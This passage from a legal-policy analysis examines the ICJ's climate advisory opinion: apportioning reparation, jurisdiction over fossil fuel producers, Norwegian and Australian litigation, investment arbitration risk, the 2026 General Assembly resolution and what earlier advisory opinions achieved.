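The Court gave no formula for apportioning compensation. Its earlier judgment in the Congo case recognised that one responsible state may sometimes have to make full reparation, and that in other cases each actor may be allocated responsibility for part of an injury. The Court quoted only the second possibility in its climate opinion. Reetz, following an earlier analysis by Paddeu and Jackson, infers from this that the Court seems to have favoured dividing compensation into shares. This protects a producer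 from paying for all the cyclone's damage, but it leaves the island to collect small sums from dozens of governments, most of which it cannot sue.

Courts also need a way to measure each state's share of responsibility. Tonmoy Halder says in *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the Court left others to turn a sound principle into a workable method. A court could count emissions on each state's territory, emissions from the fuel each state extracts, or only the emissions that exceeded what due diligence allowed. The last measure fits the law best, because responsibility follows from a breach, but it is also the hardest to calculate, because there is no agreed figure for how much each state was entitled to emit.

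A global sum would avoid some of this arithmetic. *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026) reports that Mārtiņš Paparinskis, who is leading the International Law Commission's work on reparation, cautiously reads the Court as suggesting that global sums and equitable considerations especially suit climate cases. Judge Bhandari proposed an international claims commission or a compensation fund run by the United Nations. Either could deal with thousands of claims under one set of rules, which a series of lawsuits could not. But governments would have to create and finance the commission or fund, and the large emitters have so far resisted liability. Courtoy favours a broader approach that could include debt relief, which some participants requested in the proceedings.

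### Emissions from before the rules were clear

Any share also depends on when a court starts counting emissions. Starting in 1990 would leave out more than half of human emissions up to 2019 (para. 149). The Court left it to future cases against individual states to decide the start date and whether decades of emissions can form one continuing or composite breach (para. 423). But it said that missing an emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, may have been a wrongful act (para. 221), so a state can still be responsible for a breach after the commitment period ends.

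The Cambridge International Law Journal published a criticism that the Court had sidestepped liability for historic emissions and so weakened the Opinion for the global South. Rajamani, by contrast, credits the Court with resolving the long dispute over whether historical responsibility matters. These views partly concern different questions, because a country's past emissions can increase what it must do now even if they were lawful at the time. Even on these present duties, The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* (2026) criticises the Court, much as Courtoy does, for giving more practical weight to present capability than to historical responsibility.

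Compensation for past emissions is more difficult because courts normally judge conduct by the law in force when it occurred. Courtoy argues that the Court's recognition of a customary duty allows claimants to argue that old emissions were wrongful, even though states had made no treaty commitments to cut them. A claimant would still have to show that the duty already applied to greenhouse gases in, say, 1970. Foster raises the possibility of using precaution to decide when the duty began, by asking when prudent states would have acted despite scientific uncertainty. That date might fall before the IPCC's first report in 1990, but this approach would lead to a long argument about who knew what. The coastal state's new licence raises none of these problems, because the IPCC's reports were available when its ministry signed it.

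### Finding a court

Papadaki stresses that a state can sue over a breach of a duty owed to all states (an erga omnes duty) only if both sides have consented to the Court's jurisdiction. Reetz names Australia, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom among the large emitters that have accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction by declaration. The claimant needs a declaration too, and states attach conditions to theirs. The United Kingdom's 2017 declaration excludes disputes with present and former members of the Commonwealth, so Vanuatu and Tuvalu could not use it. It also excludes claims by states that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than a year before suing. Since any state may object to a breach of an erga omnes duty, a state that has never belonged to the Commonwealth and has a suitable declaration could bring the case instead.

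The climate treaties offer less. Article 14 of the UN Framework Convention, which also applies to the Paris Agreement, allows disputes to go to the Court or to arbitration (para. 417). But only parties that have made a special declaration are bound to accept either, and very few have made one. Otherwise a claimant can insist on conciliation, which ends in a recommendation.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is more promising because states that join it generally accept compulsory proceedings, by default before an arbitral tribunal. The Court agreed that greenhouse gas emissions can count as pollution of the marine environment under that treaty (paras 339–354). The island could therefore complain about warming and acidifying seas, but not about drought inland. A producer would object that it has sovereign rights over oil in its own seabed, and that the Convention partly exempts disputes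 about those rights from compulsory proceedings. There is an exception to this exemption for alleged breaches of certain international rules protecting the marine environment, and the parties would argue largely about how far that exception extends.

| Producer | General acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction | Party to the law of the sea convention |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Norway, United Kingdom | Yes, with conditions | Yes |
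| China, Russia, Saudi Arabia | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

A state may defy a ruling even when the tribunal has jurisdiction. China refused to take part in the case the Philippines brought against it under the law of the sea convention, and it rejected the 2016 award.

The United States is the hardest state to hold accountable, although Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program (2025) notes that leaving the Paris Agreement does not free it from responsibility for climate harm. Other states could use countermeasures, which, as Reetz points out, do not require a court. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful step, such as suspending a trade commitment, that a state takes to press another state to comply with the law. It must be proportionate, and it is disputed whether uninjured states may use one. A small island state has little trade to suspend. The European Union has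 a great deal, but it would be acting on its own judgment that the United States was in breach, and the United States could retaliate.

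## How courts and licensing authorities have used the Opinion

Norway provides the clearest evidence of how the Opinion affects an oil producer. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights and Norwegian courts ruled on how the country licenses oil and gas. Judges cited the Opinion in support of stricter climate assessments, but none of the rulings stopped production. The complainants in a case about Australia's coal and gas exports are seeking much more, and their case is at a far earlier stage.

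### Exploration in the Barents Sea

In 2016 Norway granted ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic and the youth group Young Friends of the Earth challenged the decision, arguing that the government had not properly assessed its effect on the climate, including the effect of burning the fuel abroad. They lost in Norway's Supreme Court in 2020 and then applied, with six individuals, to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 states that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The court's judgment, *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), came three months after the Opinion and became final in January 2026.

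Norway won, but the judges also set minimum requirements for approving oil and gas production (judgment, paras 318–319):

1. The impact assessment must estimate the project's emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad.
2. The authorities must assess whether the project is compatible with their duties under national and international law to act against climate change.
3. They must consult the public while all options are still open.

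The judges based these requirements mainly on the Convention's right to private and family life and on their own earlier decisions. They also cited the Opinion in support, alongside advisory opinions from three other international courts (judgment, paras 320–324). They could probably have reached the same result without the Opinion.

The European Court of Human Rights summarised the Opinion in firmer terms than the original. The International Court of Justice had written that general procedures "do not exclude" assessing a single project's downstream effects (para. 298). The European Court summarised this as meaning that it was "reasonable to expect" assessments to cover those effects. A cautious sentence in a non-binding opinion has therefore helped to support a definite requirement under the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds several oil and gas producers, including Norway,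 the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

The second requirement may matter most for later cases. A ministry that must check a project against its duties under international law needs to know what those duties are, and the Opinion is the most authoritative general account of them. Claimants can therefore cite the Opinion in a dispute over an ordinary permit, even in a country whose courts would hesitate to apply customary international law directly.

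The judges refused to consider whether Norway had to phase out oil production, because the case concerned one licensing round (judgment, para. 282). They also rejected the six individuals' complaints. Three of the six were Sámi, and several described climate anxiety, but the judges found no proof that climate change had affected any of them personally with the "high intensity" that the Convention requires. The two organisations could still bring the case. *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) notes that the judges also rejected claims about discrimination, Indigenous rights and access to an effective remedy.

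Norway won because it could still correct its mistake. The judges agreed that the assessment behind the 2016 licences was incomplete (judgment, para. 330), but a Norwegian exploration licence does not entitle a company to produce oil. The company must first get approval for a plan for development and operation, and the government promised to assess the emissions from burning the fuel at that stage.

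The judges had reason to be less trusting. Another campaign group had told them that the ministry had not required such an assessment for any plan it had approved, before or after the Supreme Court's 2020 judgment. The judges themselves noted that the ministry had apparently approved several projects without one (judgment, para. 332).

The judgment did not affect production. The companies had already given up all ten licences, although Norway later licensed one of the areas again.

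### Three fields in the North Sea

Seventeen days later, a Norwegian appeal court ruled on a challenge by the same two organisations to the development of three North Sea fields. The case concerned approvals at the later stage, where Norway had promised a full assessment. The table gives each field's estimated lifetime carbon dioxide emissions, in millions of tonnes, from the Borgarting Court of Appeal's *Judgment and Decision* (2025). The net figures come from two consultancies, Rystad Energy and Vista Analyse, and allow for oil and gas that other producers would have sold instead.

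| Field and operator | Burning the fuel | Net change in world emissions (Rystad) | Net change in world emissions (Vista) | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breidablikk (Equinor) | 99.6 | −1 | +9.7 | October 2023 |
| Tyrving (Aker BP) | 12 | −0.36 | +1.72 | By November 2025 |
| Yggdrasil (Aker BP) | 267 | −41 | +19 | Planned for 2027 |

Burning all this fuel would release almost 380 million tonnes, more than eight times Norway's total domestic emissions in 2024. The companies' original impact assessments left these emissions out, and in January 2024 Oslo District Court declared the approvals invalid for that reason. The companies then wrote supplementary reports, but the Ministry of Energy found no reason in them to reverse its approvals.

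The government argued on appeal that this had cured any error. The appeal court disagreed and declared the ministry's decisions not to reverse the approvals invalid. It accepted the companies' reports for what they covered, but found that the ministry itself had not considered the total emissions from Norway's petroleum industry or compared the fields' emissions with the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit within a temperature limit. It also found that the ministry had not explained why the projects should go ahead despite the damage.

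The appeal court also held that the assessment must use the full emissions from burning the fuel, not the net figure after allowing for substitution by other producers, because emissions from oil produced elsewhere are not effects of the Norwegian project. Allowing for substitution can almost eliminate a field's apparent effect on the climate. Even Vista's net estimates are only 7 to 14 per cent of the full emissions, and Rystad's are below zero.

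Under this ruling, the ministry may still consider substitution when deciding whether to approve a field despite its emissions, provided that it looks at all the available evidence and does not rely on a single forecast. A government that wants to approve a project therefore has to report the project's full emissions, but it can still argue that the net increase will be smaller because of substitution. Elizabeth Donger goes slightly too far when she describes the ruling as treating substitution as irrelevant.

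### What the Opinion added in Norway

The two organisations argued that the approvals were unlawful under Norway's Petroleum Act, read in light of the Norwegian constitution and customary international law as the Court had described it. They also cited the Opinion's passages on cessation and compensation (paras 447 and 452) to argue that judges should enforce the procedural rules strictly.

The appeal court relied mainly on law other than the Opinion. A European Union directive on environmental impact assessment applies in Norway through the European Economic Area agreement, which the EFTA Court interprets for Norway. In May 2025 the EFTA Court advised that emissions from burning oil and gas are effects of the project that extracts them. Like the Opinion, this advice is not binding, but the Norwegian government accepted it in June, several weeks before the International Court of Justice delivered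 the Opinion. Oslo District Court had found the approvals invalid 18 months before the Opinion, and they would almost certainly have failed without it.

The Opinion probably made more difference to the content of the new assessment. Following the Strasbourg judgment, the appeal court held that the ministry had to check the projects against Norway's international obligations, and that this meant comparing their emissions with a carbon budget. It then cited the Opinion to show that the temperature limit is now 1.5°C (para. 224).

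The budget for 1.5°C is much smaller than the one for 2°C, so each field takes up a larger share of it. The companies had quoted the budget from the start of 2020, when the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The world has since emitted roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so the same field would take up a considerably larger share of an up-to-date budget.

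The appeal court also observed that the assessment requirements help Norway fulfil its customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and cited the Opinion for that duty. It did not decide whether approving the fields breached the duty, because the case was about procedure.

### Why production continued

The organisations asked the appeal court to suspend the approvals until the case was over. The judges first had to decide whether continued production would cause "significant damage". An expert witness, Helge Drange, calculated that burning one year's oil from Breidablikk would warm the planet by 0.000005°C, and one year's oil from Tyrving by 0.000001°C. The judges nevertheless had "no doubt" that extracting oil that would cause several million tonnes of emissions counted as significant damage. They made this finding under Norwegian procedural law, but it matches the Court's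 rejection of the "drop in the ocean" defence.

The judges still refused to stop production, because the harm from a sudden halt would be clearly disproportionate. The ministry had made procedural errors, but nobody had shown that it lacked the power to approve the fields. Under Norwegian law, the usual remedy for such errors is a new decision, which the authorities get some time to make. A halt would also have disrupted jobs and contracts and weakened confidence in Norway as a supplier. The judges added that international law did not require a stricter interim remedy than the directive did. The Opinion's passages on cessation therefore did not help the organisations obtain a halt.

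The appeal court gave the ministry six months to make a new decision, or two months from the final judgment if an appeal was still pending when the six months ended. Offshore Engineer's *Norway Court Rules Against Oilfield Developments* reported that output would continue and that Breidablikk and Tyrving were already producing.

The government appealed to the Supreme Court, and the hearing opened in August 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *Three Norwegian Oil Fields Up for Supreme Court Climate Case Reversal Bid* (2026). On 13 November 2026 the court ruled against the government. Drugmand (2026), in *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*, reports that it held the approvals unlawful because the government had failed to consider the fields' full climate impact, including emissions from burning the fuel overseas. The ruling alone does not show that the Opinion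 influenced the court, since the directive could support the same result without it.

The Norwegian Supreme Court's ruling probably changes how the ministry assesses new fields. Greenpeace International's *Norway Supreme Court rules North Sea oil and gas approvals invalid* (2026) quotes a claim from the winning side that the ruling "changes Norwegian oil policy forever", but the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Klimaaktivister vinder sag om oliefelter i Norges højesteret* (2026) explains that it does not prohibit use of the fields. If the appeal court's timetable still applies, the ministry has until mid-January 2027 to make new decisions, and it may approve all three fields again.

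### The complaint about Australia's exports

On 22 June 2026, ten Australians filed a complaint against their government with the United Nations Human Rights Committee. The Committee is a body of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty Australia has joined. It is separate from the International Court of Justice, and its findings do not bind states in the way a court judgment does.

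The complaint concerns government support for coal and gas exports in general, not a single mine. Earthjustice's *Ten Australians File Historic “Hard Truths” Case* (2026), a statement by one of the three groups representing the claimants, says that Australia exports around 80 per cent of the coal and gas it produces and leaves the resulting emissions out of its climate targets. The claimants want the Committee to declare it unlawful for Australia to keep approving export projects without a plan to protect its people from dangerous climate change. They also want the government to end subsidies and plan a phase-out of fossil fuel exports.

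The claimants' lawyers call the complaint the first climate claim against a country before an international court or body since the Opinion. Clark (2026) also connects the complaint with the Opinion in *Australians ask UN to curb country’s coal exports*. The claimants use the Opinion to argue that Australia has a duty to prevent climate harm and that exporting the fuel does not end its responsibility. But the Committee can decide only whether Australia violated the Covenant, so the claimants rely on their rights to life, to family and home and, for the Indigenous claimants, to culture.

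This route avoids one difficulty an island state would face. Australia has agreed to let individuals complain to the Committee, so the claimants do not need another government to sue on their behalf. They must first have tried any effective remedies in Australian courts, and they must show that they are themselves victims.

Their injuries are more concrete than those described in the Norwegian case. One claimant is a volunteer firefighter who survived when a burning tree fell on his fire engine in 2020. Another's community was submerged by floods in 2023. But linking those events to Australian exports in particular will be difficult, for the same reasons that make it hard for one state to win compensation from another.

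In 2022 the Committee had already found that Australia violated the rights of Torres Strait Islanders by failing to protect their islands adequately from the effects of climate change. That decision was mainly about adaptation, such as building sea walls in time, and a government can comply with it without closing a mine. A finding about exports would go much further. The Committee usually takes several years to decide a complaint, and filing one does not suspend any licence.

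The Australian government has been more positive about the Opinion in public than its export policy might suggest. Its foreign ministry's published talking points, *Climate Change* (DFAT, 2025), welcome a "landmark opinion". According to Mining Day's *Labor’s top lawyer warns of wave of oil and gas legal action*, documents released under freedom of information laws show that officials sought legal advice on the Opinion's implications and how to handle it.

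Sam Moorhead, a lawyer at Environmental Justice Australia, which represents the claimants, complained that the government was still refusing to assess climate harm in its proposed reform of national environmental law. In *What the ICJ ruling means for Australia's environment laws*, he argues that this refusal could put Australia in breach of international law. His legal argument is plausible for large export projects, although the Court left the details of assessment to each state.

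### Assessment, delay and refusal

A ruling against an approval can lead to a better assessment, a delay or a refusal of the project. Only a refusal reliably keeps the fuel in the ground, though campaigners often celebrate all such rulings as victories over fossil fuels.

The Opinion has contributed most clearly to fuller environmental impact assessments, though courts were already moving in that direction. *European Court of Human Rights clarifies environmental impact assessment requirements*, a commentary by the Norwegian law firm Schjødt, mentions the British *Finch* (2024) and *Rosebank* (2025) cases as part of the same development. Both rulings came before the Opinion. In *Finch*, the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that an assessment of an oil project must cover the emissions from burning the oil.

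The timing of a coal ruling in Australia could be mistaken for evidence of the Opinion's influence. Clayton Utz's *A big week for climate litigation* reports that the Court of Appeal in New South Wales struck down approval for a mine expansion in the same week as the Opinion, because the planning authority had failed to consider how emissions, including those from burning the coal, would affect the local area. According to the blog Lethal Heating (2026), the ruling came twelve hours after the Opinion, too soon for the judges to have based their reasoning on it. The case was before Australia's High Court in June 2026.

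The Norwegian case did not delay production. The organisations sued in June 2023, and Breidablikk started producing that October. In January 2024, Oslo District Court barred the government from making further decisions that depended on the approvals, but the appeal court suspended that order two months later. Tyrving also started production while the case was under way. Of the three fields, only Yggdrasil has yet to produce oil or gas, so a delay could still matter there.

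A refusal is less likely, because a court that finds a procedural error usually sends the decision back to the ministry that made it. Norway's ministry had already seen supplementary reports on the emissions in 2024 and kept all three approvals. It will now have to do a much better assessment, but its oil policy has broad support in parliament, and the appeal court allowed it to weigh energy security and state revenue against the climate.

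The requirement can still have some effect, because an official who has to state publicly how much of the 1.5°C budget a field would use, and explain why the field is worth it, gives opponents a specific decision to challenge. They can return to court if the explanation is poor, but otherwise they will have to argue that approval breaches the substantive duty to prevent harm, a question that neither the Strasbourg judges nor the Norwegian appeal court had to decide.

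A Dutch case concerns how early governments must do this work. Loyens & Loeff's *The core of the Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway ruling* describes how the group Advocates for the Future challenged a production permit at a stage before the impact assessment. Both sides can cite the Strasbourg judgment, which allows a government to postpone a full assessment, but only to a stage when it can still refuse the project.

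Outside court, governments have continued to approve oil and gas projects. In September 2025 Australia's environment minister allowed the North West Shelf gas project to operate until 2070. A month later Brazil's environmental agency licensed Petrobras, the national oil company, to drill an exploration well off the mouth of the Amazon. Neither government treated the Opinion as a ban on new or extended production, though the approvals don't prove a breach.

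Vishal Prasad, who directs the Pacific student group that started the campaign for the Opinion, told the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* that he expects more climate litigation following the General Assembly's 2026 resolution.

### When companies claim compensation

A government that cancels a project may face a claim from the company. Under an investment treaty, each state promises to protect the other's investors, for example by not taking their property without compensation. Many of these treaties also let the investor take the state directly to arbitration. The arbitrators usually cannot make the state restore a licence, but they can order it to pay damages, which may include profits the company expected to earn.

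An island state harmed by a new oil field often has no court to go to, while a foreign oil company that loses its licence may be able to go straight to arbitration, because the producing country agreed to it when it joined the treaty. The risk of having to pay the company can therefore seem more real to a finance ministry than the risk of having to pay the island.

The award against Italy in the Rockhopper case, which a committee later annulled, shows how large that risk can be. Judge Cleveland recalled the IPCC's warning about "regulatory chill", where governments delay or abandon climate measures because they fear such claims (declaration, para. 21). Chill is hard to measure because there is no judgment to count when a government drops a plan to close an oil field.

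Rockhopper sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy. The European Union and many of its member states have since left the treaty, but a sunset clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Von Bernstorff and Venzke say there are sound legal arguments against applying the clause, but a government planning to revoke a licence could not safely assume arbitrators would accept those arguments.

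Von Bernstorff and Venzke also think the Opinion has significantly strengthened governments that put their climate obligations ahead of the industry's commercial interests. The Opinion does help, because a government can now tell arbitrators that it closed a field to meet a stringent duty under international law, and that a careful investor should have expected this. But the passage von Bernstorff and Venzke quote on interpreting investment treaties comes from Cleveland's declaration, which arbitrators do not have to follow.

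The Court's caution about licences also weakens the defence. If the Court had said that states must refuse new fields, a government could argue that it had no choice. Because the Court made the answer depend on the facts of each case, the company can reply that stricter conditions would have been enough. Even if the government was right to cancel the licence, arbitrators may decide that it still has to pay, because a state can both close the field and compensate the company.

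For the same reason, the prospect of a claim does not excuse a state from its duty to prevent harm. That prospect may still affect what a court expects of a poor country (para. 292), but a rich producer would struggle to argue that it could not afford to stop.

A government is likely to owe the least compensation if it refuses a project before the company has a right to build it. The Norwegian appeal court quoted the Supreme Court's 2020 finding that a company with a licence has no legal right to have its development plan approved. The company also needs the ministry's consent to sign major contracts or begin construction before the plan is approved. A foreign investor refused at that stage would find it harder to claim that Norway had taken its property.

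Once the ministry has approved a plan, refusing the project becomes much more expensive. Investment in Yggdrasil is about 115 billion kroner (roughly US$11 billion). Equinor and Aker BP are Norwegian companies and could not normally use an investment treaty against Norway, but the appeal court still cited the disruption to companies and their contracts as one reason for refusing a halt. The environmental organisations countered that an early halt would save the state from larger losses and compensation claims later. They also argued that the companies knew the risk of skipping the assessment when they invested and should bear it.

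## How governments responded, and what earlier opinions achieved

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly, which had requested the Opinion, adopted Resolution 80/263 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The resolution welcomes the Opinion and calls on states to comply with the obligations the Court identified. Several large fossil fuel producers voted for it, but some of them still doubt the customary duty that a claim against a producer would depend on.

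### From the first draft to the final text

Vanuatu circulated a first draft in early February 2026. Twelve other states had contributed to it, including the Netherlands, Kenya, Colombia and Singapore, according to the Pacific news service PINA. The climate news outlet Drilled reports that the draft called for a "rapid, just and quantified phase‑out of fossil fuel production and use". It also proposed an International Register of Damage to collect evidence of losses from climate change.

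Neither proposal reached the final text. The phase-out became a "transition away" from fossil fuels, the strongest wording governments had agreed on at climate talks. Vanuatu's climate justice envoy, Lee-Ann Sackett, called this a "major concession". The sponsors also gave up the word "production", which does not appear in the text.

The register had a wider range of opponents. According to an AFP report carried by PINA, the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and several oil producers argued that it went beyond what the Court had said. The negotiators first replaced it with a request for a report on the idea, then dropped that too. Most EU members later sponsored the final text, so they evidently found a general statement of legal duties easier to accept than a list of losses they might one day be asked to pay for.

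In February the US State Department told its embassies that the United States was strongly urging Vanuatu to withdraw the draft resolution immediately, according to a cable quoted in Al Jazeera's *US pressures Vanuatu at UN over ICJ’s landmark climate change ruling*. Vanuatu refused to withdraw it or to weaken the verb "welcomes". Sackett said that merely taking note of the Opinion would be unacceptable. Vanuatu had hoped to pass the resolution by the end of 2025 and without a vote, but it missed both targets.

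On the day of the vote, a group made up mainly of oil and gas producers proposed four amendments. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, who work for the campaign group World's Youth for Climate Justice, give the results:

- Saudi Arabia wanted states to comply with their obligations "taking into account the views of the Court, as appropriate", instead of "as identified by the Court". This lost by 34 votes to 97.
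- Kuwait wanted to delete the follow-up item from a future agenda. This lost by 33 to 100.
- Algeria wanted to add the Paris Agreement's provisions on climate finance, and another amendment would have changed the paragraph on energy. The General Assembly voted on these two together and rejected them by 53 to 91.

The vote on the Saudi amendment is the best test of how much authority governments give the Court. Only 34 states supported the amendment, which would have let each state decide how far the Court's findings applied to it. But at least 44 of the states that then voted for the resolution had not voted against the amendment.

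The finance amendment attracted more support because its appeal extended beyond fossil fuel producers. Egypt and Ghana voted for both the amendment and the resolution. The small island states need climate finance more than almost anyone, but they opposed the amendment because they did not want to renegotiate the Paris Agreement in New York.

### What the resolution asks and what it sets up

The paragraph on fossil fuels urges states to take measures that would hold warming to 1.5°C. In the text published by the United Nations, these include "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" and phasing out inefficient subsidies that do not address energy poverty or a just transition. The paragraph allows for different national circumstances, pathways and approaches, and it begins with "urges", whereas the paragraph on general legal obligations begins with "calls upon".

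The resolution follows the Opinion closely on states' general duties, but not on fossil fuels. It summarises the Court's findings at length but omits the sentence about fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies (para. 427). The resolution's phrase "energy systems" suggests power stations and vehicles more than oil fields, so an exporter could claim to follow that paragraph while licensing new fields and cleaning up its own electricity supply. However, the resolution repeats the general duty to prevent significant harm, which still covers oil fields.

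The formal follow-up consists of one report and one agenda item. The Secretary-General is to report on ways to advance compliance during the session that opens in September 2027, using existing resources and without implying that any state is responsible for a breach. The General Assembly will then return to the subject in the session that opens in September 2028. Even some supporters want to limit the report's scope. The European Union said the report should not create new mechanisms, and Japan wanted it to be a compilation of what governments send in.

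### How the largest producers voted

Of the ten countries that produced the most oil in 2024, four voted for the United Nations resolution (Canada, China, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates), four voted against it (the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran), and two abstained (Iraq and Kuwait). The other four votes against came from Belarus, Israel, Liberia and Yemen.

Governments explained their votes on 20 May and 4 June. The table draws on UN Transcripts' automatically generated records of both meetings, including *General Assembly* (2026) for 20 May.

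| Producer | Vote | Main point in its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The Court was wrong; the climate treaties are the only source of climate obligations |
| Saudi Arabia | Against | The text treats a non-binding opinion as a source of new duties |
| Russia | Against | 1.5°C is a political goal, and the duty is not owed to all states |
| Iran | Against | The text turns voluntary commitments into binding ones |
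| India | Abstained | Its obligations arise only from the UN climate negotiations |
| Nigeria | Abstained | The text demands a transition without the finance to pay for it |
| Kuwait | Abstained | States never negotiated the text line by line |
| China | For | The Paris temperature goal still includes "well below 2 degrees" |
| Canada | For | Customary law on climate change is not yet fully developed |
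| United Kingdom | For | It still has reservations about applying customary law to the climate |
| Australia | For | Its vote does not mean it agrees with everything in the Opinion |
| Norway | For | Only the Opinion itself states the Court's findings with authority |
| United Arab Emirates | For | The text creates no new obligations and determines no liability |

The Canadian and British reservations are politely worded but important. If there is no customary duty and the exporter's climate plan satisfies the Paris Agreement, the case against a new licence loses most of its legal basis. On this point, Canada and the United Kingdom are closer to the United States than their votes suggest.

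Some newer producers saw no conflict between supporting the resolution and drilling. Guyana, whose oil output has grown rapidly, sponsored the resolution. So did Suriname, which told the General Assembly that it would continue to develop its oil and gas.

These explanations are also evidence of what customary law requires. Bryce Rudyk, legal adviser to the Alliance of Small Island States, told Drilled that the resolution was meant to get states to agree with the Court's conclusions, so that those conclusions would become the current understanding of international law. Russia argued that such a divided vote cannot show any shared belief about the law. Shetye and colleagues quote Vanuatu's lead counsel, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, who sees "broad acceptance of the most critical parts of the opinion". This is true of most states but much less true of those that produce most of the oil, and a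 future court will find statements in the record to support either side.

### From consensus to a vote

The General Assembly requested the opinion by consensus in 2023, with 132 co-sponsors. The 2026 resolution had 64 sponsors when Vanuatu submitted it and 90 by the time it passed. The United Kingdom co-sponsored the 2023 request but not the 2026 resolution.

Part of this decline was probably unavoidable. Governments could support asking the Court a question without committing themselves to its answer, but by 2026 they knew the answer. The consensus had also hidden some opposition. The United States told the General Assembly in May that it had never supported the request, although it had not called for a vote in 2023. Türkiye said that several delegations had wanted a shorter and more cautious text, which might have passed without a vote. But a text that only noted the Opinion would have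 shown little about whether governments accepted it, so Vanuatu seems to have been right to prefer a more definite text with 141 votes.

The vote was of limited help at the next climate conference, COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026. PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026) reports that Vanuatu said there that the Opinion had to guide the talks. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) records that governments failed to agree on a concluding "pact". According to Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026), the European Union and others rejected a draft that omitted fossil fuels. They had also demanded language on fossil fuels at earlier conferences, so their refusal is weak evidence that the Opinion changed anyone's position. The difference in procedure matters more, because a majority can pass a resolution in the General Assembly, but climate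 conferences decide by consensus, so a few producers can block an agreement there even after heavily losing a General Assembly vote.

### What happened after three earlier opinions

Powerful states have rejected the Court's advice before. The three best-known examples concern nuclear weapons, Israel's wall in the occupied West Bank and the Chagos Archipelago. In each case, the General Assembly voted to request an opinion and voted again after receiving it.

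| Opinion | Vote on the request | First vote after the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (1996) | 78 to 43, 38 abstentions | 115 to 22, 32 abstentions |
| The wall (2004) | 90 to 8, 74 abstentions | 150 to 6, 10 abstentions |
| Chagos (2019) | 94 to 15, 65 abstentions | 116 to 6, 56 abstentions |
| Climate change (2025) | No vote | 141 to 8, 28 abstentions |

Support grew after each of the three earlier opinions. A government that sees a request as an indirect lawsuit can oppose it, but opposition is harder to justify once the Court has answered. The climate request began with no recorded opposition, so its support could only fall. A vote commits a government to little, however, so a better test of an opinion's effect is whether the objecting states later changed their arguments or conduct, or lost allies.

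### Nuclear weapons: 21 years to a treaty without the nuclear powers

In 1994 the General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court answered in July 1996 that using them would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not decide whether use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split 7 to 7 on this conclusion, and it passed on the casting vote of the President, Mohammed Bedjaoui. Three of the seven judges who opposed it voted that way because they thought every use was unlawful.

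The judges did agree unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations. This finding had a more lasting influence than the rest of the opinion. Malaysia led an annual General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on that basis, and Costa Rica circulated a model treaty in 1997. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose preamble repeats the Court's wording on the duty to negotiate. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

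So the opinion changed the argument, but because it was qualified, it also gave objecting states something to quote. A 2006 British government white paper on replacing the country's nuclear submarines cited the opinion as having rejected the claim that any use of nuclear weapons would necessarily be unlawful. Russia did something similar with the climate opinion in May 2026, when it reminded the General Assembly that the Court had not called greenhouse gas emissions unlawful in themselves.

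The 1996 opinion had less effect on alliances. It helped non-nuclear states to organise, but it did not separate the nuclear powers from their allies. All the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 treaty negotiations, and so did every NATO member except the Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the treaty. The opinion was also not the main cause of the treaty, because the treaty's supporters relied at least as much on three conferences in 2013 and 2014 about what a nuclear explosion would do to people.

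The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons has had no clear effect on how states behave. No nuclear-armed state has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The world has far fewer warheads than in 1996, but the decline began in the late 1980s and owes much more to agreements between Washington and Moscow than to the opinion. In 2021 the United Kingdom raised the ceiling on its stockpile. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued the nuclear-armed states to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament that the Court had announced in 1996. Only the cases against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom went forward, and in 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when they were filed. The Court has never ruled on whether any state has met that duty.

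### The wall: wide agreement and continued construction

The opinion on the wall was much clearer. In July 2004, seven months after the request, the Court advised by 14 votes to 1 that the parts of the wall Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory were unlawful. It said Israel must stop building them, dismantle them and pay for the damage. The Court added, by 13 to 2, that other states must not recognise the resulting situation or help to maintain it.

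European governments were the first to shift, with EU members largely abstaining on the request for the opinion but all 25 later voting for the resolution demanding that Israel comply. Palau and the Marshall Islands, now among the strongest supporters of the climate opinion, joined the United States in voting against that resolution. Israel kept the support of the United States, its most important ally, and the Security Council did not enforce the opinion.

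The opinion became a standard reference in legal argument. The European Union's highest court cited it in 2019 when it ruled that food from Israeli settlements must carry a label saying so. In a further opinion in July 2024, the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's entire presence in the occupied territory was unlawful. The General Assembly gave Israel 12 months to leave, but Israel had not withdrawn when the deadline passed in September 2025.

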